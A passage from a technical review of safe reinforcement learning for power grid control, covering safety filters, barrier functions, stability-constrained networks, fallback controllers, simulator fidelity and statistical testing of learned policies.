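This check assumes that the model and forecast are right and that the breakers operate as commanded. A steady-state model also leaves out what happens in the seconds after switching. Checking N-1 security takes much longer. For the 3,400-branch grid described earlier, it would take nearly six minutes per proposal, longer than a five-minute step, so the filter would need parallel computers or a shortlist of outages.

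Malik tested such a filter on Grid2Op. It replaced any action predicted to load a line above 98% with no action. The policy could only disconnect one line or leave the grid unchanged, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps, less than 17 hours of grid time. The "two-level" policy chooses an abstract goal that a lower layer carries out.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejections per episode |
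|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid with line outages | Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus grid with line outages | Policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14-bus grid with line outages | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Random actions with filter | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
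| Large grid | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival time over 20 episodes. On the large grid, where the study's default was five episodes, every controller survived to the end, and the full system's peak loading was almost the same as that of the ordinary policy without a filter. The results tables do not include a controller that always does nothing. That comparison matters because disconnecting a line seldom relieves a congested grid, so much of the filter's success may come from replacing bad disconnections with no action.

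### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h(x)$ measures how far the system is from a limit. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. (Some authors reverse the signs.) For the solar farm's bus, $h=1.050-v$. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

so each step can use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining margin. If $h$ starts out positive and every step meets the condition, $h$ never becomes negative. Control engineers call this forward invariance.

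With $\alpha=0.25$ and a margin of 0.020, the next margin must be at least 0.015, so the voltage may rise only to 1.035. At 0.0065 p.u. per Mvar, the filter allows 0.77 Mvar instead of 3.1. At the following step, the voltage may rise to about 1.039. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the slowdown and gives the same result as the projection. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces performance but gives slow equipment and operators more time to react before the voltage reaches the limit.

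The guarantee depends on every safe state having at least one available action that satisfies the condition, whatever happens to demand and weather next. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists this feasibility problem and deadlock among the main open problems for barrier filters. A deadlock might arise if a policy repeatedly tries to reconnect a line and the filter blocks it each time because a neighbouring line would overload. Redispatching first would make the reconnection safe, but neither the policy nor the filter selects that action.

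### A barrier in the reward: emergency load shedding

Researchers also use barrier functions during training, which is a much weaker form of protection. Vu and colleagues subtracted a barrier term from the reward of their load-shedding policy:

$$R_t=r_t-c\sum_i\frac{1}{(V_i-b_t)^2}$$

$V_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$, $c$ is a weight, and $b_t$ is the voltage that the recovery standard described earlier requires at time $t$. The policy could shed up to 20% of the initial load at each of three buses per time step. It trained on nine scenarios that combined three fault locations with fault durations of 0, 0.15 and 0.28 seconds.

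In a test with a 0.15-second fault at one of the training locations, three buses missed the deadline for recovering to 0.9 p.u. under a policy trained without the barrier, and two of them also missed the deadline for 0.95 p.u. With the barrier, all four monitored buses recovered in time. The barrier policy also did better on a fault at a bus where it had not trained, but that result comes from a single location.

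Vu and colleagues argue that the policy will almost surely never cross a voltage bound, because crossing it would make the reward minus infinity. This doesn't hold in a simulation that advances in steps, because with a bound of 0.90, a voltage can go from 0.92 to 0.88 in one step without being exactly 0.90, where the penalty is infinite. The penalty is also symmetric around the bound, so before weighting it is 10,000 at both 0.91 and 0.89, and only 100 at 0.80. Below the bound, it shrinks as the voltage falls, and the rest of the reward has to counteract this. The result shows that the barrier can improve training, but nothing checks the policy's commands once it is in service.

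### Networks that guarantee stability

Some controllers break limits because they overcorrect. Suppose a bus would sit at 1.010 p.u. without control, and each Mvar of reactive power from an inverter shifts its voltage by 0.005 p.u. The inverter absorbs 6 Mvar for every 0.01 p.u. above 1.000 and supplies 6 Mvar for every 0.01 p.u. below it. It first absorbs 6 Mvar, which lowers the voltage to 0.980. It then supplies 12 Mvar, which raises the voltage to 1.070, and each swing is three times as large as the last.

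Two restrictions prevent this. The response must be monotone, which here means that a higher voltage never leads to more reactive power. The inverter must also move only part of the way to its target at each step:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\epsilon\,(\phi(v_t)-q_t)$$

Here $q$ is the reactive power and $\phi$ is the learned response. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prove that the voltages settle at a single resting point $v^*$ if $\phi$ is monotone and

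$$\epsilon<\min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1+L^2\|X\|^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the response and $X$ is the grid's sensitivity matrix.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the resting point that shrinks at every step. Here it is $D=(v-v^*)^\top X^{-1}(v-v^*)$. Substituting the update rule gives one term from the old distance, one from the controller's response, and a cross term. Monotonicity makes the cross term zero or negative, which leaves

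$$D_{t+1}\le\big[(1-\epsilon)^2+\epsilon^2L^2\|X\|^2\big]\,D_t$$

The bracket is below 1 exactly when $\epsilon$ is positive and below $2/(1+L^2\|X\|^2)$. In the example, $L\|X\|=600\times0.005=3$, so any positive $\epsilon$ below 0.2 works. With $\epsilon=0.15$, the voltage goes from 1.010 to 1.0055 and then 1.0037, and settles at 1.0025.

The proof assumes a linearised model of a branching feeder without loops, and real power that stays constant while the voltages settle. It does not establish where they settle. If the bus would be at 1.070 without control and the inverter can absorb only 2 Mvar, the voltage settles at 1.060, which is stable but above the limit.

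Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, trained monotone networks that use only local voltage measurements. In simulations of standard test feeders, these networks cut the cost of correcting voltage disturbances by more than 26.7% compared with a linear controller, and shortened recovery by 23.6% on average. Standard reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reports a similar pattern, with an average cost about 18% below the best linear controller's.

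Yuan and colleagues relax the restriction so that inverters that share measurements need only be monotone as a group. They tested this on a 49-bus model of a university microgrid with 13 controllable solar generators, using 22 days of data for training and another day for evaluation. A combined cost of voltage deviations and losses fell from 2.38 without control to 0.77 with local measurements and 0.70 with full communication, compared with 0.46 for optimal power flow. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the monotonicity requirement and partly to missing data from buses without controllers. The networks learned by imitating optimal power flow solutions, so the experiment supports the use of monotone networks but not of reinforcement learning to train them.

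The argument for frequency control is similar. Each generator's frequency deviation $\omega_i$ follows

$$M_i\dot\omega_i=p_i-D_i\omega_i-u_i(\omega_i)-\sum_jB_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

where $M_i$ is inertia, $p_i$ the net power input, $D_i$ natural damping, $u_i$ the power that the controller removes, and the sum the power that flows to other buses. If $u_i$ rises with frequency and is zero at zero deviation, it acts like friction: it removes energy when a machine runs fast and adds power when it runs slow. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, use an energy-like Lyapunov function to prove that the frequencies then settle. The result does not depend on the exact inertia or grid layout, but it assumes lossless lines, constant voltages, and angle differences below 90 degrees between connected buses.

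Cui and colleagues build the network from straight segments whose slopes cannot be negative. In a 39-bus simulation with more detailed generator models, its average loss was about 11% lower than that of the best linear controller. A network without this restriction also appeared to train successfully, but caused large oscillations when it ran. Each training episode covered only two seconds, so a low training loss was weak evidence of stability.

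These controllers are local regulators. A supervisory program could send them new response curves every hour, and checking each curve for negative slopes and excessive steepness would be enough to identify the bad ones.

### Why a safe next step is not enough

A filter that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves no way to avoid violating a limit later. Suppose a line carries 380 MW and has a limit of 400 MW. Wind power behind it may rise by 15 MW per five-minute step for four steps, and a conventional plant behind the same line can cut its output by at most 10 MW per step. At 17:00, the policy proposes keeping the plant's output unchanged. The filter predicts a flow of 395 MW and approves the action.

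| Time | Plant left alone at first | Plant cut from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 380 MW | 380 MW |
| 17:05 | 395 MW | 385 MW |
| 17:10 | 400 MW | 390 MW |
| 17:15 | 405 MW | 395 MW |
| 17:20 | 410 MW | 400 MW |

By 17:10, the plant is cutting as fast as it can, and no available action can prevent the overload. The mistake was made at 17:00, when every predicted value was within limits.

A better filter keeps the system inside a smaller set $S$ of states from which it can always stay safe. If the wind can still rise for $k$ more steps, the flow must not exceed $400-5k$ MW. At 17:00 this gives 380, so the plant has to start cutting immediately. In general, Tabas defines the safe actions as

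$$\Omega(x)=\{u\in U:\ f(x,u,d)\in S\ \text{ for every } d\in D\}$$

where $U$ contains the available actions, $D$ the possible disturbances, and $f$ gives the next state. $S$ is called a robust controlled-invariant set because some controller can keep the system inside it whatever the disturbance. The guarantee fails if the wind rises by 20 MW when $D$ stops at 15. If engineers choose a very large $D$, they may find that no useful set exists.

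Computing $S$ for a full grid is hard. Tabas computes it for a linear model of a 9-bus grid, together with a simple linear controller that keeps the system inside $S$. The learned policy then chooses among the safe actions. In simulation, it had a lower cost than the linear controller and kept the system within its limits. A comparison policy trained with penalties for violations also stayed within the limits by the end of training but violated them in testing.

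### When no action is safe

A line trip can put the grid outside its limits before the filter can act. Uncertainty can also leave the filter with no action it can prove safe. In the solar farm example, suppose the voltage at a customer further along the feeder is 0.932 p.u. and must be at least 0.950. If each Mvar might raise the voltage by as little as 0.005 p.u., the solar farm must inject 3.6 Mvar to be sure of reaching that minimum. But if each Mvar might raise it by as much as 0.0065 p.u., the limit at the farm's own bus allows only 3.1 Mvar, so no command is sure to meet both limits.

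A filter that rejects every unsafe action can block one that would reduce an existing overload. If a line is at 118% of its rating and a redispatch would bring it down to 106%, a filter with a 100% threshold rejects the redispatch and leaves the line at 118%. This may help explain why average peak loading still reached 1.14 with the filter in Malik's outage tests. The filter also has to simulate doing nothing and compare the two outcomes.

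The usual mathematical remedy is to let the limit give way at a high price:

$$\min_{a,\,\delta\ge0}\ \|a-\tilde a\|^2+M\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\ell(a)\le1+\delta\ \text{ for every line } \ell$$

A large $M$ makes the filter prioritize reducing the worst overload over following the policy's proposed action. Engineers still have to rank the limits in advance, because a line can often tolerate a 6% overload for several minutes, while voltage can collapse in seconds. The filter should alert the operator whenever $\delta$ is above zero, because the policy was probably not approved for that grid condition.

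### Handing over to the fallback controller

The fallback controller should take over when the filter finds no safe action, when it rejects several proposals in a row, or when the policy's output or data does not arrive on time. The takeover is easier if the learned policy only chooses setpoints. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes heating and cooling systems in which a supervisory program suggests setpoints and the local control loops stay unchanged. A utility can arrange its controls the same way, so that switching to the fallback changes only the source of the setpoints.

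The new source may want a very different setpoint. Suppose the policy has an inverter at 3.0 Mvar, and the fallback is a proportional-integral controller, whose output is the present error times a gain plus an accumulated term $I$. With an error of 0.004 p.u. and a gain of 200 Mvar per p.u., the proportional part is 0.8 Mvar. If $I$ started at zero, the command would drop from 3.0 to 0.8 Mvar and the voltage would fall by 0.011 p.u. at once. Setting

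$$I_0=q_{\text{now}}-K_p\,e=3.0-0.8=2.2$$

makes the fallback's first command equal to the last one sent. While on standby, the fallback must keep resetting $I$ this way. Otherwise it goes on accumulating errors that it has no power to correct, and takes over with a wildly wrong value.

For a fallback that is a fixed rule or table, the control system can limit how fast the setpoint moves:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\mathrm{clip}(s_{\text{fallback}}-s_t,\ -r,\ r)$$

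where "clip" cuts the change to at most $r$ in either direction. If the policy left a substation at 1.010 p.u. and the old rule wants 0.995, a limit of 0.005 per step spreads the change over three steps. The limit should not apply when the present setpoint is itself the danger. A bus at 1.07 needs the correction straight away.

The system also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. If the policy returned as soon as one proposal passed the filter, the two controllers could alternate every few minutes and wear out the equipment. A utility might first require an hour of acceptable proposals and an operator's consent.

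### What is left to learn

A good filter can make the policy almost unnecessary. The projection already contains a grid model, the limits and a solver, and its objective is to stay close to the policy's action. If engineers changed that objective to minimising the cost of losses, they would have a small optimal power flow and no need for a policy. This is a serious argument against using learning for voltage control on a well-modelled feeder.

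The case for learning is stronger for topology actions, which are much easier to check than to find. Learning can also help when an action has consequences beyond the filter's horizon. For example, a filter may correctly allow a battery to discharge at noon even though its energy would be worth more at 18:00.

Running other controllers behind the same filter, such as the old rule, random choices, or doing nothing, directly tests how much learning adds. In Malik's large-grid test, it added only a little. Random actions with the filter survived as long as the learned policy did, but their average peak loading was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the learned policy.

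The intervention rate is the share of decisions that the filter changes or rejects. In Malik's outage tests, the filter rejected about 15% of the ordinary policy's actions and 0.1% of the two-level policy's. Malik takes a low rate as a sign that the policy has learned safe behaviour, but it could also mean that the policy mostly did nothing, that the test was easy, or that the filter's model missed the danger. An intervention may also fail to enforce the limit, as in the solar farm example, where one correction was not enough to keep the bus voltage below 1.050.

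An average intervention rate does not show when the interventions happen. At a rate of 1%, all three of a day's corrections could fall in the busiest hour of the evening, and the filter would then be correcting a quarter of the decisions made when the grid has the least room for error. Engineers should therefore record the time, grid conditions and size of each correction. A rise in the rate from 1% to 5% over a month may be an early sign that the grid has changed since training.

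Training with the filter switched on can make the policy depend on it. If requests for 6 Mvar and 60 Mvar are both corrected to 3.1 Mvar, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the smaller request. A small training penalty proportional to the size of each correction discourages this dependence. Engineers can then run the policy in a simulator with the filter switched off and measure how far it exceeds the limits.

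## Testing a learned policy in simulation

A simulator can reveal a policy's mistakes only if it models the events through which they cause harm. Grid2Op, which researchers used for most of the topology results described so far, solves one power flow for each five-minute step. Digital Substation reports that the Iberian cascade lasted about 90 seconds, so all of it would fit between two steps.

### What the simulator must contain

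| Task | Core model | Usual time step | Easily left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology actions and redispatch | Steady-state power flow | 5 minutes | Relays that trip overloaded lines |
| Slow voltage control | Steady-state power flow with tap changers and capacitors | Seconds to minutes | Tap delays and late meter data |
| Frequency control | Generators, governors and converters | Milliseconds | Plants that do not respond to frequency |
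| Stability and emergency control | Full dynamic model | Milliseconds | Stalling motors and actual relay settings |
| Microgrids that run mainly on inverters | Electromagnetic transients | Tens of microseconds | The inverters' own control software |
| Pump scheduling | Hydraulic model of pipes, pumps and tanks | Minutes | Level switches that start pumps by themselves |

A steady-state power flow can check line and voltage limits but not the balance between generation and load, because it assigns any surplus or shortage to one "slack" generator. This simplification is acceptable when the grid settles long before the next decision.

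A simulator for frequency control must model the imbalance between generation and demand. The training simulator in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fast Frequency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2020) combines the frequency equation from the previous section with models of governors and power converters, and simplifies the network to keep training fast. *Andes_gym* (Cui and Zhang, 2022) provides a ready-made environment with more detailed dynamic models. PSERC, a US university research centre, has connected a learned voltage controller to the commercial simulator PSS/E, using a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid.

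A policy can pass every steady-state test and still leave the grid prone to oscillation. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, trained two versions of a PPO agent on a simulated 9-bus grid. Both lost reward for overloads, including those that would follow the loss of a single line. One version also earned reward for the damping ratio

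$$\zeta=\frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\omega^2}}$$

of the oscillation that dies away most slowly, where $\sigma$ is its growth rate (negative if it shrinks) and $\omega$ its angular frequency. Both versions had almost no overloads in 500 test episodes. But the first left damping to chance, while the second raised it by adjusting the generators' voltage setpoints.

In its best episode, the second version reached a damping ratio of 15.37%, compared with 7.78% under a policy that acts only on overloads. At those ratios, an oscillation shrinks by about 62% and 39% per cycle, respectively. A power flow calculation does not show this difference. However, simulating the dynamics is slow, and training took about 15 hours per agent for a grid with only nine buses.

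The simulator also needs to model protection carefully. EPRI notes that fast voltage changes on Spain's 400 kV grid caused overvoltages on the 220 kV side, where protection then disconnected equipment. A simulator for transmission voltage control therefore needs to include both voltage levels and the settings installed in the relays.

The policy should also receive data with the same delay as in service. Smart-meter readings typically arrive only at the end of the day, according to *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (2022). One version of its environment therefore gives the policy live SCADA measurements but meter readings from the same half hour of the previous day. On a sunny day after a cloudy one, those readings would miss most of the solar output.

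If the policy only advises an operator, the simulator must model the operator too. Suppose the voltage at a bus is 1.035 p.u. and rising by 0.002 p.u. a minute when the policy recommends connecting a reactor. If the operator takes eight minutes to approve, the voltage will have reached 1.051 p.u., above the limit. Engineers can take approval times from control-room logs. They should also simulate cases in which the operator refuses or has already taken a different action.

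### Varying the model and replaying recorded days

No simulator has exactly the right parameters, so engineers can train a policy on many slightly different versions of the simulator. In domain randomisation, the training program draws new physical parameters at the start of each episode. For the capacitor bank described earlier, it might draw a short-circuit power between 1,200 and 2,000 MVA, so the bank's voltage step would range from 0.025 down to 0.015 p.u.

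*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that randomisation promotes robustness only within the chosen range. If an outage cut the short-circuit power to 900 MVA, the step would be 0.033, a value that did not occur in the policy's training. Very wide ranges can also reduce performance. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation made car-racing policies more robust but too conservative to perform at their best. Engineers should base the ranges on field measurements and outage studies.

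Randomising parameters cannot add a mechanism that the model lacks. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, keep the operator's model and train a neural network to predict its error:

$$\hat x_{k+1}=S_{\text{op}}(\hat x_k)+R_\theta(W_k)$$

Here $S_{\text{op}}$ is the operator's simulation of the next state, and $R_\theta$ is the learned correction, based on recent measurements $W_k$. The correction is trained on disturbances recorded by fast sensors. The researchers tested the method on a 68-bus benchmark, using a second simulation in place of the real grid. A utility with recordings of only mild disturbances would have little reason to trust the correction in a severe one.

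Recorded days provide realistic patterns of weather and demand. *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) trained agents for a steelworks' microgrid by cycling through 400 days of renewable output and prices. The agents received forecasts with 90% accuracy, while the simulator used the actual values. With perfect forecasts, the agents would have learned to rely on information that control rooms don't have.

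Engineers should replay a grid's recorded demand, weather and outages and let the simulator recalculate the voltages, rather than replay the recorded voltages, which already contain the effects of the operators' actions. They should first include the operators' recorded actions to check whether the simulator reproduces the recorded voltages, and only then replace those actions with the policy's. NERC's *MOD-033-3* (2025), a draft update of the model-validation standard, requires a similar comparison and names state-estimator results as one possible reference.

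### Connecting real hardware to a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment exchanges signals with a grid that a computer simulates in real time. The equipment may be just the controller or may include inverters that draw and supply actual power through an amplifier. Such tests expose delays, noise and faulty interfaces before the equipment is connected to a real grid.

The German Aerospace Center tested a learned voltage controller in *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022). A real-time computer simulated a small low-voltage grid. One power amplifier reproduced the grid's voltage at a customer's connection point, and another acted as the customer's converter. The agent chose a new reactive power value for the converter every second.

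Holding the voltage at its nominal value took between −3 and 4.6 kvar of reactive power in the software model and between −4.5 and 6.5 kvar with the hardware, or about 50% more. The voltage took seven half-second steps to respond to a change in power with the hardware, compared with five in the software model. The agent still kept the voltage within 0.005 p.u. of nominal in the part of the test shown.

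That agent had trained on the hardware, so the result does not show that a policy trained only in software would have worked. The researchers also attribute the extra reactive power to capacitors inside the amplifier. A laboratory rig has its own modelling errors, which engineers have to separate from those of the grid model.

*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) moved trained agents between simulators. The agents learned in a simplified model of three microgrids and then ran in a real-time model with 50-microsecond steps. When false commands lowered the voltage setpoints of all three main inverters, the system became unstable without the agents but stayed within bounds with them. The researchers had first made the generator and inverter models identical in both simulators, so the test exposed the agents to fast effects missing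 from the simplified model, but not to errors in equipment data.

Other tests examine communication. Ma, Ghamizi and Rodriguez Cortes (2025), in *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, sent data from a simulated 9-bus grid through SCADA to a neural network in the cloud. *Asynchronous Integration of Real-Time Simulators for HIL-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2023) describes a test in which a conventional voltage controller in Athens controlled a simulated feeder in Kassel, Germany. The controller sent commands every five seconds, and changing the simulator's reporting interval from 0.5 to 4 seconds made little difference. A learned policy needs the same check because it may depend on the exact timing used in training. In *OptiQU* (2026), a voltage-control project, every algorithm must pass a test with laboratory inverters and emulated communications before field use.

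### The ISO New England study

ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in six US states, took part in an early test of learned voltage control from an operator's point of view. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a standard 14-bus grid, a synthetic 200-bus grid based on Illinois, and ISO New England's own model. That model represents individual breakers and has about 21,000 buses. Merging the buses separated only by breakers reduced it to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches.

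Each episode began with a different pattern of load and generation. The agent changed voltage setpoints, a power flow calculation gave the resulting voltages, and the agent tried again if any were outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. It earned a positive reward when all voltages were within that range, a negative one when they were not, and a large penalty if any voltage was outside 0.8 to 1.2 p.u. or the power flow calculation failed.

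| Test | Grid | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong line impedances in training | 14-bus and 200-bus | 10,000 training, 5,000 test | Near-best scores, usually after one action |
| Fixed or continuous setpoints | 200-bus | 10,000 training, 4,000 test | The continuous agent learned faster and adapted better |
| Loss of one of the ten most heavily loaded lines | 200-bus | 20,000 training, 10,000 test | The agent continued to correct voltages |
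| Ten new single or double outages, after training on 20 others | ISO New England | 5,000 test | One action corrected every violation |
| Extra reward for leaving tap changers alone | 200-bus | 20,000 training, 10,000 test | Fewer tap changers moved |

To test the effect of impedance errors, the researchers trained agents on models with incorrect line impedances and tested them on the correct model. The errors were 8% on one line, 20% on one line, or a random value between −20% and +20% on every line. The agents still controlled voltage well, although the errors had some effect on power losses. One reason may be that the agent receives the voltages after each action and can correct a poor first attempt.

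With the original reward, the agent moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of the 10,000 test cases. The researchers then added $\varepsilon N$ to the reward, where $N$ is the number of devices left unchanged, and the agent made fewer moves as $\varepsilon$ increased. Too large an $\varepsilon$ would bring back the trade-off described earlier. If correcting the voltage requires moving all 17 devices, doing nothing earns a higher reward once $17\varepsilon$ exceeds the difference between the rewards for good and bad voltages.

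Shi and colleagues conclude that the agents are suitable for real-world grid management. The tests support only the narrower claim that a learned agent can find setpoints that satisfy a power flow model, even after some outages it has not trained on. The impedance tests varied only line data and did not use the New England model. They did not cover missing equipment or wrong protection settings, which contributed to past blackouts. In some outage cases, losing the line removed the voltage violation before the agent acted, so those successes are not evidence of the agent's ability.

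The tests also use a power flow calculation that gives only the settled result of each action. They leave out the time tap changers take to move, what relays do in the meantime, oscillations, late measurements and the reactions of other controllers.

Later work has separately filled some of these gaps. Papadopoulos and colleagues added damping, but on a much smaller grid. The open-source foundation LF Energy (2026) hosted a talk on topology agents that advise operators after an outage. These agents were trained inside a standard N-1 security analysis, again with individual breakers in the model. ISO New England has since presented work on using generative AI for dynamic security studies, as well as a tool that predicts transmission outages from the weather.

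### Building the test set

If engineers split data into training and test sets by assigning five-minute steps at random, the test set may contain 17:05 on a day whose 17:00 and 17:10 are in the training set, and grid conditions at those times are usually very similar. It is better to hold out whole years, outages and network configurations for testing. Engineers also need a separate validation set for choosing between versions of the policy, so that the test set remains unused until they have chosen.

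*Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) acknowledges that it evaluated its policy on the same year it trained on, so the policy's performance in other years is untested. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses separate episodes for training and evaluation, and its largest grid includes planned maintenance and a simulated attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues set aside 500 of 60,000 episodes for testing, but the same random process generated them all, so the policy was tested only on new days similar to those it trained on.

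The test should include every credible single outage. For a grid with 3,400 branches, testing each branch outage under twelve combinations of season and demand gives 40,800 cases. Simulating an hour of each case, with 12 power flows per case, takes 489,600 power flows, or under 14 hours at ten per second. Generator losses and credible double outages add more cases.

A test set should include cases that no policy can survive. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) excludes one line from its N-1 checks because losing it always causes a cascade within three steps. Excluding it makes sense when comparing actions, since it would make all of them look equally bad. Test results should still include the loss of that line, listed separately, because it shows that the grid itself is not N-1 secure.

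For larger combinations of outages, engineers have to search for the dangerous ones. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) uses a 39-bus grid with 46 branches, which gives 1,035 pairs of outages. It labels the worst 52 as dangerous and allows 80 exact checks. Checking 80 pairs at random would find about four of the dangerous ones, so a good search first ranks the pairs with a quick approximation. The pilot ignores voltage limits, which a full test would have to include. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) cites a screening method that kept only 0.14% of four-line combinations on a 118-bus grid, including the worst case.

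Those methods find outages that are bad for the grid. To find the policy's own mistakes, engineers can search for the scenario $x$ with the largest regret:

$$\max_x\Big[\max_h J(h,x)-J(\pi,x)\Big]$$

$J$ is the score, $\pi$ the learned policy, and $h$ any of several established rules. Regret is high in a scenario where the old capacitor rule holds the voltage but the policy does not, and zero where the grid collapses under every controller. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) developed this search for computer networks, and it would work for a grid if engineers restricted the scenarios $x$ to credible conditions. Failing to find a high-regret scenario does not prove that none exists.

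The test should also include weather and demand beyond the historical record, in realistic combinations. A heatwave raises demand, lowers the ratings of overhead lines and reduces the output of some power plants. If each effect had a one-in-20 chance per day and a simulator drew them independently, all three would coincide on average once in 8,000 days, or about 22 years. If heat causes all three, they can coincide as often as once in 20 days. A utility whose record demand is 10,000 MW might therefore test the policy on hot days with demand of 10,500 and 11,000 MW, using the line ratings and plant outputs expected in such heat.

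### How many failure-free years are enough

Handpicked and worst-case scenarios reveal weaknesses but cannot measure how often the policy would fail. Measuring this rate requires randomly drawn scenarios and a clear definition of failure, such as any loss of load that the policy's action caused.

If failures occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in ten years, this chance must be at most 5% when $\lambda=0.1$:

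$$e^{-0.1T}\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{\ln 20}{0.1}\approx30\text{ years}$$

That is roughly 1,560 independent weeks. Computers can simulate the weeks in parallel, but each week needs its own randomly drawn season, weather, demand and outages, and a realistic starting state. If every week began with all lines in service, the test would miss failures that develop during long maintenance outages.

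One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47 simulated years, and two raise it to 63. At ten power flows a second, simulating 30 years in five-minute steps takes less than four days on one computer, without N-1 checks. Testing the transmission policy whose break-even rate was one blackout in 1,000 years requires about 3,000 simulated years, which would take a year to compute.

A good policy can fail the test through bad luck. One that fails once in 100 years on average still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 simulated years. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad policy will pass by chance. Among 20 policies that each fail once in ten years on average, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 30 years without a failure. After changing a policy, engineers should therefore test it on weeks not used in earlier tests and report the earlier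 attempts.

Correlated scenarios make the evidence look stronger than it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no failed power flows in 50,000 test steps. If the steps were independent, that would put the failure rate below 0.12% per 20-step episode. But five agents ran the same 500 episodes, so each agent's results support only a rate below 0.6%. The 5,000 New England scenarios include only ten different outages. Even if engineers had chosen those ten at random, ten successes would be compatible with failure after as many as 26% of all outages.

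Historical weather records also limit what a simulation can test. A type of storm that occurs in one year out of ten has a 35% chance of being absent from a ten-year record. If it is absent, shuffling those ten years into 1,560 different weeks will not produce it.

Benchmark success rates cannot be converted into failures per year. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), which did better by disconnecting some lines before the simulated attacker could exploit them, completed 189 of 208 scenarios. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on scenarios like these is between about 6% and 14%, but nobody knows how often a real grid would face such scenarios.

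### Rare-event sampling

Most simulated weeks are uneventful, so engineers can save time by simulating dangerous ones more often and correcting for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\text{failure in }x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

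Suppose a certain line fails in one week out of 1,000, and the policy loses control in 10% of those weeks, or one week in 10,000 overall. Engineers simulate 1,000 weeks and make the line fail in half of them, so the policy loses control about 50 times. They weight each loss of control by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the more frequent line failures. The estimated rate is therefore 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001 per week, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 weeks for the same accuracy.

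The saving applies only to dangers that engineers have identified. If the policy survived all of the other 500 weeks, which had no line failure, that would show only that it fails in fewer than 0.6% of normal weeks, or less than about once every three years. Ruling out unexpected failures in normal weeks still takes close to the full 1,560 weeks.

*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) shows how much importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. The method picks one limit violation, draws a grid state in which it occurs, and counts how many other violations occur with it, so that overlapping violations are not counted twice. With 10,000 samples, it estimated a probability below $10^{-22}$ to within about 0.24%. However, the method has to draw directly from the states that violate each limit. The researchers could do this because they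 assumed a normal distribution for the differences in voltage angle, but nobody has such a simple description of the states in which a neural network will fail.

Adaptive methods use the results of earlier simulations to search for states where failures occur. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios and shifts the next batch towards the most relevant ones. The method can still miss a separate cause of failure if no early batch included scenarios close to it.

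Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone and copies promising runs instead. Engineers define a series of worsening conditions, such as minimum voltages of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90 p.u., followed by collapse. They start 1,000 runs, save the states of those that reach 0.94, and start another 1,000 from there, with new random demand and outages. If 10% of runs reach the next level each time, the probability of collapse is

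$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.0001$$

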